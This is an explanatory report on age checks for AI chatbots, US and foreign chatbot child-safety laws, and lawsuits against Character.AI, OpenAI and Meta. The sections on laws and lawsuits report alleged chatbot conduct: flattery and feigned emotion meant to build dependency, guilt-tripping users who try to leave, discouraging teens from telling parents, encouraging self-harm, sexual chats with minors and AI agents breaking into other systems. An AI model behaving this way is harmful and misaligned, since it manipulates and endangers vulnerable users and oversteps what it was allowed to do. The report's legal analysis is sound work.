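Face estimation needs only a selfie or short video. A model trained on many faces of known age estimates how old the person looks, without identifying them. Since the model can be wrong by several years, Ofcom recommends a challenge age above the legal limit. If a service sets it at 25, someone who looks 22 has to prove their age another way. A higher challenge age stops more 17-year-olds but also makes more adults go through a second check.

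Age inference, Ofcom's term for predicting age from behaviour, uses a model to compare the age a user states with what they do on the service. OpenAI finds many of its teenage users this way. Because the model needs some activity to analyse, a minor can use the product for a while before the company reacts. This delay may be tolerable on a service that admits teenagers, but it makes the method unsuitable for an adults-only one.

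Alternatively, the phone or app store can check age once for many apps. Since April 2026, Singapore has required app stores to stop under-18s from downloading unsuitable apps, such as dating apps. The stores can use identity documents, credit cards, face scans or patterns of use to determine age.

ITIF prefers a "child flag" that parents could switch on when setting up a child's device. Apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block the child, and adults would not have to prove their age. But the flag would be optional, and apps would treat a child as an adult if the parents never switched it on or the child borrowed a parent's tablet.

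### How often checks fail

Makers of software that estimates age from faces report high accuracy. ITIF cites a figure of 99.3% for 13- to 17-year-olds from Yoti, one of the largest suppliers, but doesn't state the age threshold, which greatly affects the result. Software that flags everyone who looks under 25 will catch nearly all teenagers, but also many 20-year-olds. Lowering the threshold to 18 would wrongly block fewer adults but miss more minors, especially 17-year-olds.

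Dating apps are a test of how well age checks keep teenagers out of an adults-only service. Ofcom examined four that used face estimation and photo identification. It also had data from a panel of internet users whose phones record which apps they open. In December 2025, 12% of 15- to 17-year-olds on the panel visited at least one of the three dating apps with the largest reach, the same share as in May, before the new rules. Visitors spent between one and four hours on each app in December, so some had probably got past the age page.

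The December figure comes from a sample of 118 teenagers, about 14 of whom had visited, so the true share could be roughly 6% to 18%. Still, a check that worked well should have produced a visible fall. Ofcom found weaknesses that might explain the result. Two of the four services had no liveness detection, and several used no challenge age. The services have since begun to fix both problems.

Very few children aged 8 to 14 visited the dating apps. That fits the idea that errors concentrate near the age limit, although younger children may be less interested in dating.

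The services later identified fewer than 0.04% of age-checked users as minors. This could mean that the checks worked, but given the panel data, it may instead mean that the services rarely notice minors who get past the checks. A chatbot company that reports few underage accounts could likewise be failing to notice them.

Ofcom has particular doubts about predicting users' ages from their behaviour, which four large social media services use as their main method. It compared the number of users who received child protections on these services with its own estimates of how many children used each one. In some cases, the number receiving protections was consistently lower. Part of the gap may come from Ofcom counting people who were not logged in, but Ofcom concluded that some services may have missed a significant proportion of their child users. It has not published error rates, and it did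 not examine OpenAI's system.

Checks can also push minors towards other products. Almost half of the pornography sites that children visited had no age check, even though the ten most popular sites in the UK all did. Koh expects the same with chatbots, because users can move to whichever has the fewest restrictions. Bypassing a check seems less common. In one Ofcom survey, about 5% of children admitted to getting around a strong age check in the past year, though some may not have wanted to admit it.

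### A worked example

The number of minors who get past a check depends on how many try as well as on how accurate it is:

minors admitted = users × share who are minors × share of minors the check misses

Suppose a million people want to use a companion app whose age check misses 10% of minors and wrongly blocks 5% of adults. The table shows how the results change as the app becomes more appealing to minors.

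| Minors among the million | Minors admitted | Adults wrongly blocked | Adults blocked for each minor kept out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (10,000) | 1,000 | 49,500 | 5.5 |
| 10% (100,000) | 10,000 | 45,000 | 0.5 |
| 30% (300,000) | 30,000 | 35,000 | 0.13 |

The check is equally accurate for every app, but the app that attracts the most minors lets in 30 times as many as the one that attracts the fewest. The third app would need a check that missed only 3.3% of minors to cut the number it lets in from 30,000 to 10,000. It could get the same result by changing its design or advertising so that only a third as many minors tried to use it.

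The last column gives a reason not to put the same check on every chatbot. On an app that few minors want, the check inconveniences more than five adults for each minor it stops. It would do little good on a chatbot for tax accountants but a great deal on an app full of anime characters.

If Mochi, the invented app with the talking fox, had 200,000 minors among its million users, a check with the same error rates would still admit about 20,000 of them, or 2.6% of everyone admitted. That is close to the share of minors on the invented dating site that the ICO placed within the Children's Code. The ICO's other dating site, where the share was 0.01%, fell outside the Code. To reach that level, Mochi's check could miss only about one minor in 2,600.

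The single miss rate also hides differences by age. Suppose half of 100,000 minors are 13 and half are 17, and the check misses 1% of the younger group and 19% of the older. It still misses 10% overall, but 9,500 of the 10,000 minors who get in are 17. A regulator who worries mainly about younger children might find that acceptable, but a strict limit of 18 applies equally to both groups.

Letting users who fail one age check try another also changes the numbers. The 32 services Ofcom studied offered three methods on average, and some allowed such retries. If a minor could attempt three independent checks, each with a 10% miss rate, the chance of passing at least one would be 27%, so about 27,000 of 100,000 minors would get in instead of 10,000. Real attempts are not independent, since a 17-year-old who looks 16 to one program will probably look young to the next. But three attempts would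 also cut the number of wrongly blocked adults from 45,000 to about 110, so a company that wants to be fair to adults has to accept more minors or use more reliable methods.

The price of each check is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Ofcom estimated a median cost of about six pence, or £60,000 for a million users, although set-up costs can be a bigger burden for a small company. Losing customers may cost more. Daily visits to about 21,000 pornography sites fell by around a third after UK checks began, and Ofcom could not tell how much of the fall came from minors rather than adults.

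### Privacy and access

Age checks meant to find minors must also cover adults. ITIF objects that requiring identity documents forces adults to give up their anonymity, and that some adults have no such documents. Losing anonymity matters more with companion chatbots than with most products, because users may tell them about an illness, an affair or a wish to die. If a company linked those conversations to users' passports, a leak could do serious damage.

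In 2025 a leak through an outside company that reviewed age appeals for Discord may have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Many users of apps that estimate age from faces may never need to show a document, but those the software misjudges often do. In the worked example, the 45,000 wrongly blocked adults would have to hand over more data than the adults who passed.

Supporters of age checks reply that a service doesn't need to keep the evidence of a user's age. Several of the pornography sites Ofcom examined receive only a pass or fail from an outside supplier, and two social media services process the face scan on the user's own device. The Age Verification Providers Association blamed the Discord leak partly on a system not designed for sensitive data. These are good arguments for some methods, but an ordinary user can't see whether a company has deleted a photograph.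 Among people who had given up online pornography over concerns about proving their age, 71% told Ofcom they did not trust the outside companies that run the checks.

Predicting age from behaviour avoids asking users for passports, and several social media services told Ofcom that they had chosen it for that reason. On a chatbot, however, the company has to analyse how people use a service in which they may confide private matters. This can feel more intrusive than having a bank confirm that a customer is over 18.

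ITIF also argues that excluding minors cuts them off from support at hours when no friend or relative is awake. This objection applies mainly to the ban, since a company can use the same check to give teenagers a safer version, as OpenAI does. It is stronger against adults-only companion apps, where a 16-year-old who fails the check gets no access.

Zhang Renwen, a communication researcher at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told Koh that youth safety filters should be on by default for all users. The filters would then protect a 15-year-old who had lied about their age or never signed in. Adults who wanted a violent or romantic story would have to ask the company to remove the filters, and the company would need to check the ages of only those who asked.

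## Chatbot laws that limit features by the user's age

In 2026 New York and California adopted laws close to Zhang's proposal. They require a chatbot company to either establish that a user is an adult or give that user the protections meant for minors. Both laws mainly regulate features, so a regulator enforcing them never has to decide whether a chatbot attracts minors.

LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, counts 12 states with some form of consumer chatbot law by July 2026. The earlier laws mostly required companies to disclose that the user was talking to a machine and to respond to signs of suicidal thinking. New York's 2025 AI companion law, for example, requires companies to refer users at risk to a crisis centre and to remind all users every three hours that they are not talking to a human (WSHU, 2025). It remains in force alongside the new law.

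### New York's twelve unsafe features

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text, New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), applies to far more than companion apps. A "covered AI companion" is any generative AI system that people talk to in ordinary language and that gives ongoing, adaptive responses. ChatGPT, Gemini and homework helpers all fit this definition. Chatbots for customer service, research or technical assistance are exempt only if they can't respond on other topics. Systems that a business uses internally are also exempt.

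A company may offer an unsafe feature only if it does not know that the user is a minor and has used an accepted method to determine that the user is not one. A company that never checks its users' ages therefore can't offer these features to anyone.

Until the attorney general's rules on age checks take effect, a company can take a user's word that they are a minor, but a user who claims to be an adult must pass an age check. The company must offer at least two methods, one of which either avoids government identity documents or keeps the user anonymous to the company, and it must delete the data immediately after the check.

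The table sets New York's twelve features beside the nearest rule in California's SB 1119, which the next part explains.

| Unsafe feature in New York | Nearest California rule for minors |
|---|---|
| Suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has human emotions | No claim to be sentient, conscious, human or capable of emotion |
| Implying a personal, professional or authority relationship | No romantic interest, and no claim to understand the child through a special relationship |
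| Personal opinions or emotional appeals | No discouraging the child from taking breaks |
| Flattery or sycophancy | No praise out of proportion to the context |
| Unprompted questions about the user's emotions | No encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support |
| Using personal or health details from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours ago | Memory of earlier conversations off by default |
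| Deceiving minors about being a machine | Periodic notices that the chatbot is AI |
| Other companionship features that the attorney general names | None |
| Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse | No encouraging these, plus a crisis protocol |
| Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoiding help | No discouraging the child from seeking help, and no advice on hiding use |
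| Putting engagement above safety guardrails | No suggesting that the child needs to return often |
| Sexually explicit material | No obscene or sexual abuse material |

New York's list of restricted features is broader than California's on almost every point. Under New York's list, a chatbot that calls itself a pupil's maths tutor may be implying a professional relationship, and one that says it prefers the second draft of an essay may be giving a personal opinion. If a 13-year-old mentions a nut allergy, the chatbot can't use that fact when it suggests a recipe two days later. California's memory rule, by contrast, exempts information necessary for the child's safety.

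Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, told the Associated Press that several of New York's categories are broadly worded or undefined, which she thinks leaves unclear where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). This uncertainty is costly because the penalty can reach $25,000 per violation and the ban covers output "at any point" in a conversation. California requires only "reasonable measures" to prevent the behaviours it lists. A company in New York could still argue that a stray compliment is a model error and not a "design feature", which is what the law prohibits.

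New York's limit has a clearer effect on chatbots that play characters. A chatbot that plays Scaramouche in the first person, with moods and grudges, suggests that it is a living character with human emotions, so the limit appears to rule out most of the role-play that minors on Character.AI's Discord server described. A chatbot could still write them a story about Scaramouche in the third person. The limit also applies to adults who haven't passed an age check, even if they don't want its protection.

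Only the attorney general can enforce these rules. Besides penalties, the state can seek damages and the company's profits from a violation, and can require the company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The law also voids any contract term that waives a user's protection, so a company can't use its terms of use to shift responsibility to a 15-year-old.

### California: check age or protect everyone

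California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243 (2025), covers AI systems that give human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It excludes customer service bots, video game characters and standalone voice devices, and requires every operator to have a protocol for suicidal users. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the law gave minors extra protections, such as a reminder every three hours to take a break, only when the operator knew they were minors. An operator could therefore avoid those duties by not finding out users' ages.

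A stricter bill that year, AB 1064, would have barred companies from offering minors any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of certain harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it but promised to build on SB 243. Common Sense Media and OpenAI then jointly proposed a ballot measure but dropped it after child safety groups objected to its content and the process.

On 10 September 2026, Newsom signed SB 1119, called "Adam's Law" after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose family is suing OpenAI over his death. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), keeps the definition from SB 243 but removes the condition that the operator knows a user is a minor. An operator that does not determine each user's age by the methods the law names must treat all users as children (people under 18), and may not relax the default settings for anyone unless it actually knows the person is an adult.

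The default settings address several of the features that keep minors using a chatbot. For a child:

- the chatbot does not carry information from one conversation into the next;
- push notifications are off;
- a single session lasts at most one hour;
- chatting with all of the operator's companion chatbots together stops at two hours a day.

Only a parent can change these settings, so a 14-year-old without a linked parent account can't change them. Users aged 16 and 17 can return to saved conversations, and an operator may turn on memory for them by default if it has effective safeguards against the chatbot becoming less safe as it remembers more.

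The operator must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from, among other things, diagnosing or treating a child's health problems, unless it is a regulated medical device, and asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going. The operator must not sell a child's personal information or use what the child says in chat to profile them for advertising. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, it must assess the risks to children and take measures to reduce them.

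These design duties start on 1 July 2027. SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's protections for known minors, and the deletion has no delayed start date. Most California laws take effect on the 1 January after enactment, so the old protections would end six months before the new ones begin, unless another statute covers those months.

#### Audits and penalties

An independent auditor must check each chatbot, or set of comparable chatbots, by 1 January 2029 and every two years after that. The auditor examines whether the company has followed the law's requirements, which don't include limiting a chatbot's appeal to minors. The company must publish a summary of the report. The full report stays confidential, though the attorney general can demand it for cause.

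Companies with less than $500 million in revenue the previous year are exempt from audits until 2032. The exemption will probably cover most dedicated companion apps, leaving the first audits mainly for OpenAI, Google and other large companies. The American Innovators Network had argued that the bill would cost startups disproportionately. But small apps that offer anime-style girlfriends are the least likely to have a safety team.

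The legislature weakened other parts during the summer. As amended in June, the bill required annual audits, allowed outside researchers to study anonymised audit data, and let families claim punitive damages. The final law includes none of these provisions. However, the legislature strengthened the restriction on push notifications, from a ban during certain hours to a default ban at all hours.

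Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. If Mochi, the invented app, negligently exposed all of its 200,000 minors to one prohibited behaviour, and they all lived in California, the maximum would be $1 billion. A court is unlikely to impose that much, but the penalty grows with the number of minors the app has attracted, so its appeal to minors still has some legal weight. A child who suffers actual harm can also sue, as can a parent on the child's behalf. Emotional harm must amount to serious distress.

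### How California treats an adults-only product

SB 1119 exempts operators from most of these duties, including risk assessments, default settings, limits on flattery and audits, if they determine their users' ages and admit no children. These operators must publish a general description of how they check age and keep it accurate. They must also still meet the SB 243 duties that apply to all users, such as the suicide protocol.

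An adults-only claim can therefore replace nearly all the design rules if the company backs it with an age check. However, California's standard for that check is weak. SB 1119 relies first on the state's Digital Age Assurance Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Orrick. *Civil Code section 1798.501*, as published by Public.law, requires the company behind a device's operating system to ask for the user's age or birth date during account setup. The company then sends apps a signal with the user's age bracket, such as 13 to 15.

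Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* explains that the operating system company bases its age signal solely on what the account holder enters and doesn't have to verify it. When a parent sets up a child's phone, the signal is better than a question on a chatbot's own sign-up page, because the parent has less reason to lie. But a 15-year-old who sets up a phone alone can enter an age of 25 for every app on it. When an operator can't determine age from the signal, it has to use the age rules in California's law on addictive social media feeds.

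Suppose Mochi bans under-18s and reads the age signal from users' phones, and that 70% of the 200,000 minors who want to use it have phones with their true age. Mochi would turn away 140,000 of them and admit 60,000, who would make up about 7% of its remaining 860,000 users. It would comply with SB 1119 by reading the signal and publishing a paragraph about it, and the fox could still tell those 60,000 minors that it loves them.

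### Claim and design together

The grid below shows how each law treats a chatbot that tells the user it has feelings for them, under three kinds of age claim. "Checked" means that the company admits only people whom an accepted method identifies as adults. The last column covers the GUARD Act, a bill in Congress to keep minors off companion chatbots, which has not become law. The California column assumes that the duties scheduled to start in July 2027 are in force.

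| Age claim | Feature | New York | California | GUARD Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Present | Unlawful for every user | Unlawful, since everyone counts as a child | Unlawful without an age check |
| None | Absent | Lawful | Lawful with child settings for everyone | Probably not a companion, so only disclosures |
| Adults only, self-declared | Present | Unlawful for every user | Unlawful, since everyone counts as a child | Unlawful without an age check |
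| Adults only, self-declared | Absent | Lawful | Lawful with child settings for everyone | Probably not a companion, so only disclosures |
| Adults only, checked | Present | Lawful | Lawful if the company publishes how it checks | Lawful |
| Adults only, checked | Absent | Lawful | Lawful if the company publishes how it checks | Probably not a companion, so only disclosures |

The second pair of rows repeats the first because an adults-only claim based on self-declaration makes no difference under any of the three laws. Once the company checks ages, the feature becomes lawful no matter how many minors the product attracts. Replacing the fox with a plain grey box would not change any cell in the table.

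The laws also largely excuse mistakes in the age check. In New York, a company that has used an accepted method breaks the rule only if it actually knows that a particular user is a minor. It therefore has a reason to check carefully once but little reason to check again. Glas's vape, by contrast, keeps checking that the registered adult is the one using it.

Companies that admit teenagers, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, have to run separate versions for minors and adults. Whether a law applies to them depends on how it defines a chatbot, and the industry has focused some of its lobbying on that definition. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies want states to word their safety rules so that some key products are exempt. New York's definition leaves little room for such exemptions. California's depends on whether a chatbot can meet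 social needs, which a company could dispute for a product it sells as a search or study tool.

The laws do little about what attracts a minor before the first chat. Neither state restricts the characters on an app store page, the drawing style, or fan videos on TikTok. Neither restricts streaks or coins, although California's two-hour limit reduces what a child can earn from them. Both states place their firmest restrictions on warmth, memory and appeals to stay.

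### Washington and Oregon

Washington's HB 2225, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, comes closer to a youth-appeal test. Its protections for minors apply when the operator knows a user is a minor or when the chatbot is "directed to minors". The operator must then remind users every hour that they are talking to AI and take reasonable measures against sexual content and manipulative techniques. Those techniques include feigned loneliness or guilt when a user tries to leave, as in the replies De Freitas and colleagues recorded.

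The phrase "directed to" resembles the wording of COPPA, the federal law on children's data, and a court might borrow COPPA's factors, such as animated characters and marketing plans. Those factors would be harder to apply here because COPPA covers children under 13, whose tastes differ more from adults' than a 16-year-old's do. Mochi's fox, for example, is as popular with adults as with teenagers. "Directed to" also suggests an audience the company was aiming for, which is narrower than the audience it happens to attract.

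If a court found that Mochi was directed to minors, Washington's protections would apply despite its 18+ rule. This is the main difference from California and New York, where a successful age check is enough for the protections not to apply. Appealing to minors does not itself violate Washington's law, but it triggers the limits on chatbot behaviour. A company that obeys those limits can keep the fox, much as Epic kept the flying school bus in Fortnite.

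Oregon's SB 1546 takes effect on the same day but has no such wording. Its extra protections apply when the operator knows or has reason to believe that a user is a minor. A user's mention of a ninth-grade biology test might give the operator a reason, but a cartoon on the home page isn't evidence of any particular user's age. Unlike New York and California, Oregon restricts unpredictable rewards meant to keep minors engaged. It also lets people sue for $1,000 per violation, so enforcement doesn't depend on the attorney general.

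### The GUARD Act

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the GUARD Act with a bipartisan group of cosponsors in October 2025. The first version would have required an account and an age check for every AI chatbot (U.S. Senate, *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025*, 2026). The Judiciary Committee replaced that text and unanimously approved the new version on 30 April 2026 (Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026).

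Hawley's substitute, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026), limits the account and age-check requirements to AI companions. It defines an AI companion as a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction, either by showing lasting affection for the user or responding to the user's emotional disclosures, or by keeping up a persona and presenting itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity. Almost everything on Character.AI would qualify. ChatGPT might qualify when a 15-year-old confides in it about a break-up, depending on how a court reads "simulates".

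Companies would have to freeze every existing companion account on the day the law took effect, 180 days after enactment, and reopen only those of verified adults. A typed birth date would not be enough to verify age. Companies would then have to recheck users' ages periodically, which New York and California don't require. They would have to block any user identified as a minor, and each violation would carry a civil penalty of up to $250,000. A company could also face a criminal fine of up to $250,000 for knowingly or recklessly offering a chatbot that engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or induces them to harm themselves.

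The bill would require companion chatbots to be limited to adults, with a stronger age check than California's. It would not address designs that attract minors. States could keep any law at least as protective as the federal one, so New York's rules for general chatbots would probably remain in force.

ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) objects that the bill gives parents no say and that companions can help minors as tutors, coaches or therapists. The objection about parents has some force because SB 1119, by contrast, lets a parent loosen a 15-year-old's settings or turn the chatbot off, though this relies on parents linking their accounts and paying attention. The objection about benefits is weaker for tutors, since a chatbot can teach algebra without a persona or professions of affection.

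The Senate had not voted on the bill by late June. On 29 June the House passed a package of children's online safety measures, but its differences from the Senate's versions left the outcome unclear, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). In August a Senate committee advanced four more proposals, some of them on chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless". When Hochul signed New York's law in late October, Levy still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI. He added that President Trump had warned states not to regulate it.

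### Rules outside the United States

Australia's industry codes, which eSafety registered, have applied to companion chatbots since March 2026. They require age checks before a service gives users sexual or other high-risk material. The codes regulate content more than users' relationships with chatbots, the weakness that Fraser and colleagues identified.

The European Union's AI Act bans systems that exploit a person's age to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban could cover a chatbot that manipulates children, but a regulator would have to prove both the distortion and the likely harm, a burden similar to the one the FTC faced over Joe Camel.

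In the UK, the Online Safety Act covers chatbots that search the web, produce pornography or let users share what they create, so some one-to-one companion chatbots fall outside it. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. The Children's Code already applies to chatbots that minors are likely to use, but it covers only data handling.

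China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026, bar companies from offering minors virtual partners or relatives. The ban applies to the type of relationship, so companies could still offer minors a cartoon character that acts as a study partner.

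## Lawsuits and regulators' action against chatbot makers

The strictest chatbot laws start in 2027, so most cases against chatbot makers have relied on older, general laws. State attorneys general have used laws against deceiving consumers, parents have sued over defective products, and Italy's regulator has applied data protection law.

### How general law reaches a chatbot's appeal

Every US state has a consumer-protection statute, and many give the state powers similar to the FTC's over unfair and deceptive practices. A statement, including an age limit, is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. If Mochi, the invented app with the talking fox, told parents that minors could not use it while its own data showed that a fifth of its users were under 18, the company would knowingly be making a false claim.

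However, the wording of the claim matters. A bare "18+" rating may mean only that the company thinks the app is unsuitable for minors, and the fox doesn't contradict that. A state would have to show that parents read the rating as a promise to keep children out. The company could also cure the deception without removing the fox, by disclosing on Mochi's sign-up page that nobody checks ages and that many teenagers use the app.

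A state that challenges the design itself as an unfair practice must prove substantial injury, as the FTC had to in the Joe Camel case. An injured user can sue under product liability law, arguing that a safer design was feasible or that the maker failed to give a warning. Makers generally have to allow for foreseeable users, so a design that appeals to children, such as a cartoon fox, helps the plaintiff show that the maker could have foreseen that children would use the product.

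| Legal theory | What the plaintiff must show | What youth appeal contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | A misleading claim about age or safety | Evidence that the claim is false |
| Unfair practice | Substantial injury that users can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh | Possibly the practice itself |
| Product liability | A defect that caused an injury | Evidence that the maker should have expected young users |

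### The private suits against Character.AI

Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022, and its terms of use allowed Americans aged 13 and over. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued the company after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that its characters had drawn him into an emotional and sexual relationship. According to her complaint, the app was rated 12+ in the app store until about July 2024, when the rating changed to 17+. For a time, then, the app store and the terms gave different age limits. Two Texas families sued the company in December 2024, and one alleged that their daughter had started using the service at nine.

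In May 2025 federal judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, including its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech under the First Amendment, the defence the alcohol industry relies on most. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's alleged facts are true, so Conway made no finding about what the chatbot did.

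No jury ruled on those facts. Miller (2026) reported in January, in *Character AI, Google avoid risks by settling US case over chatbot safety*, that Character.AI and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired its founders, agreed to settle with the parents. Conway's ruling is therefore useful to other plaintiffs, but no appeal court has reviewed it.

Meanwhile, the company had given teenagers a separate, more restricted model in December 2024 and ended their open-ended chats in November 2025. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* quotes the company calling these steps "more conservative than our peers". That was fair, since ChatGPT still lets teenagers chat freely.

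### Kentucky's suit and Disney's letter

Kentucky's attorney general sued the company and its two founders on 8 January 2026. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) comes close to directly accusing the company of appealing to young people. It alleges that the characters "were designed to entice children" and gives examples from *Paw Patrol*, *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*. It contrasts the company's claim that child safety is a "top priority" with allegations that the chatbots had sexual conversations with minors, encouraged self-harm and gave mental health advice while posing as therapists.

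Kentucky also disputes that the 2025 limits work. It alleges that a child can still reach open-ended chat by entering a false birth date, and that the "Stories" feature, which remains open to minors, produces romantic and violent scenes. The company had announced that it would use age-estimation software, so investigators could largely settle the dispute with a few dozen test accounts.

Proving that the company meant to entice children will be harder, because users wrote many of the characters. The complaint cites the founders' earlier work on LaMDA, a chatbot that Google chose not to release, as evidence of what they knew. It quotes a 2023 interview in which one founder, Noam Shazeer, said large companies worry about products that can say anything and that a startup could "move faster". The quotation suggests he knew the technology was risky, but it has no bearing on whether he wanted 12-year-old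 users.

In autumn 2025, Disney demanded that Character.AI remove Disney characters, partly because it said the chatbots could be dangerous to children, and Character.AI complied. A rights holder can demand the removal of characters that attract minors without measuring that appeal or proving that anyone was harmed. But it can do this only for its own characters, and it may choose not to. Scaramouche, the most popular character on the service, belongs to the maker of Genshin Impact, which may welcome the publicity.

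### The bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million, which the company blamed on high development costs. According to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

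The 40 attorneys general gave their warning about a future buyer two days after the filing. They also called the limits on minors incomplete. The Illinois Attorney General added that the states' investigation had identified potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law, though no court has ruled on them.

The company then chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the opening bidder for the app. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the buyer's founders had incorporated it one day earlier. Character.AI asked the court to keep the name of the buyer's financial backer confidential, but The News International names an investment fund, Octave Fund I. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected that the proposed terms did not restrict how the buyer could use or resell users' conversations,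 and that state law barred a transfer of the platform without the safeguards that consumer-protection and companion-chatbot laws require.

If the judge accepts the second argument, the sale order could make the company's voluntary limits binding. Similarly, in 1997 the FTC kept seeking an order against the Joe Camel campaign after Reynolds had already ended it.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with a bid worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney won a $20 million licence to some of the technology, which excludes the app and users' chats. The company promised in the Character.AI team's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that no accounts or data of users under 18 would go to the buyer, and described the buyer as committed to the company's safety standards. The court plans to hear the case on 7 and 8 December,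 and the company expects to complete the sale around the end of the month.

The promise about accounts answers much of the states' privacy objection, but it depends on knowing which users are minors. Of the 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million belong to people who registered as minors. If a 15-year-old registered as 25, the buyer may receive that user's chats along with the adults' chats, unless the company's software has detected the false age. The buyer may also receive the old chats of someone who joined at 16 and has since turned 18. The states had asked the court to protect conversations that users had as minors, whatever their age now.

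The promise also doesn't stop the new owner from admitting minors again, and the owner may have a financial reason to do so. The cash price would cover about three months of losses at the company's recent rate, and one registered US account in ten belongs to a minor. The new laws in New York, Washington and Oregon take effect a day after the expected completion date, but California's main design duties don't begin until July. In a state without a chatbot law, an attorney general would have to start over under the general statutes that Kentucky is using.

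### Eight states against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the lawsuits share lawyers and much of their text. Florida had sued in June, so nine state courts may now consider similar claims. All but Arizona of the eight states have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), whereas 42 attorneys general from both parties took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta.

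The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They count ChatGPT's 12+ and 13+ age classifications among the false assurances. Unlike in a typical case over an adults-only product, the states don't need to prove that the design attracts minors, because OpenAI openly allows teenagers to use ChatGPT. They need to prove only that it is less suitable for a 13-year-old than the label implies.

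In their manipulation charge, the states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to flatter users and mimic human emotion in order to build dependency and increase use. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities. The states also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent and without taking adequate steps to identify children. Many of the other allegations have little to do with minors, such as those about bad medical and tax advice and AI agents that broke into other companies' systems.

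The states suing OpenAI want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). An order would matter even if it only required the teen protections OpenAI already has, because OpenAI could not then drop them when a competitor did without them.

#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI responded that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports that the company says the service is for people aged 13 and over, and that those under 18 need a parent's permission. OpenAI also said that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day.

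Neither figure rules out a serious problem for a minority. If 95% of teenagers used ChatGPT for 10 minutes a day and 5% used it for 105 minutes, the average would still be under 15 minutes. A teenager who writes essays with ChatGPT may also confide in it, as many students in the JED survey did with chatbots. Laura Zimmerman of Common Sense Media questioned whether OpenAI knows which of its users are teenagers, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026), an Associated Press story.

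Timing may help OpenAI more. According to the same story, all the allegations may date from before August 2026, when the company launched ChatGPT for Teens. The states reply that the new version is not clearly safer, and Common Sense Media said in October that some of its protections did not work as intended. The group urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it had a safe version for teenagers. OpenAI could hardly enforce an adults-only rule while people can use ChatGPT without an account.

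### Meta's minimum age and its $18 billion settlement

Many of the claims against OpenAI follow the states' cases against Meta, whose stated minimum age for Facebook and Instagram is 13. In their 2023 federal complaint, the states alleged that Meta knew the limit was not working. They cited an internal estimate that more than four million children under 13 were using Instagram in 2015, and alleged that Meta had received more than 1.1 million reports of underage users since early 2019 but disabled only a fraction of those accounts.

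In that case, Meta's own records allegedly contradicted its public claim of a minimum age, which supports a charge of deception. The reports about individual accounts were also relevant to whether Meta had the "actual knowledge" of children under 13 that brings a general-audience service under COPPA.

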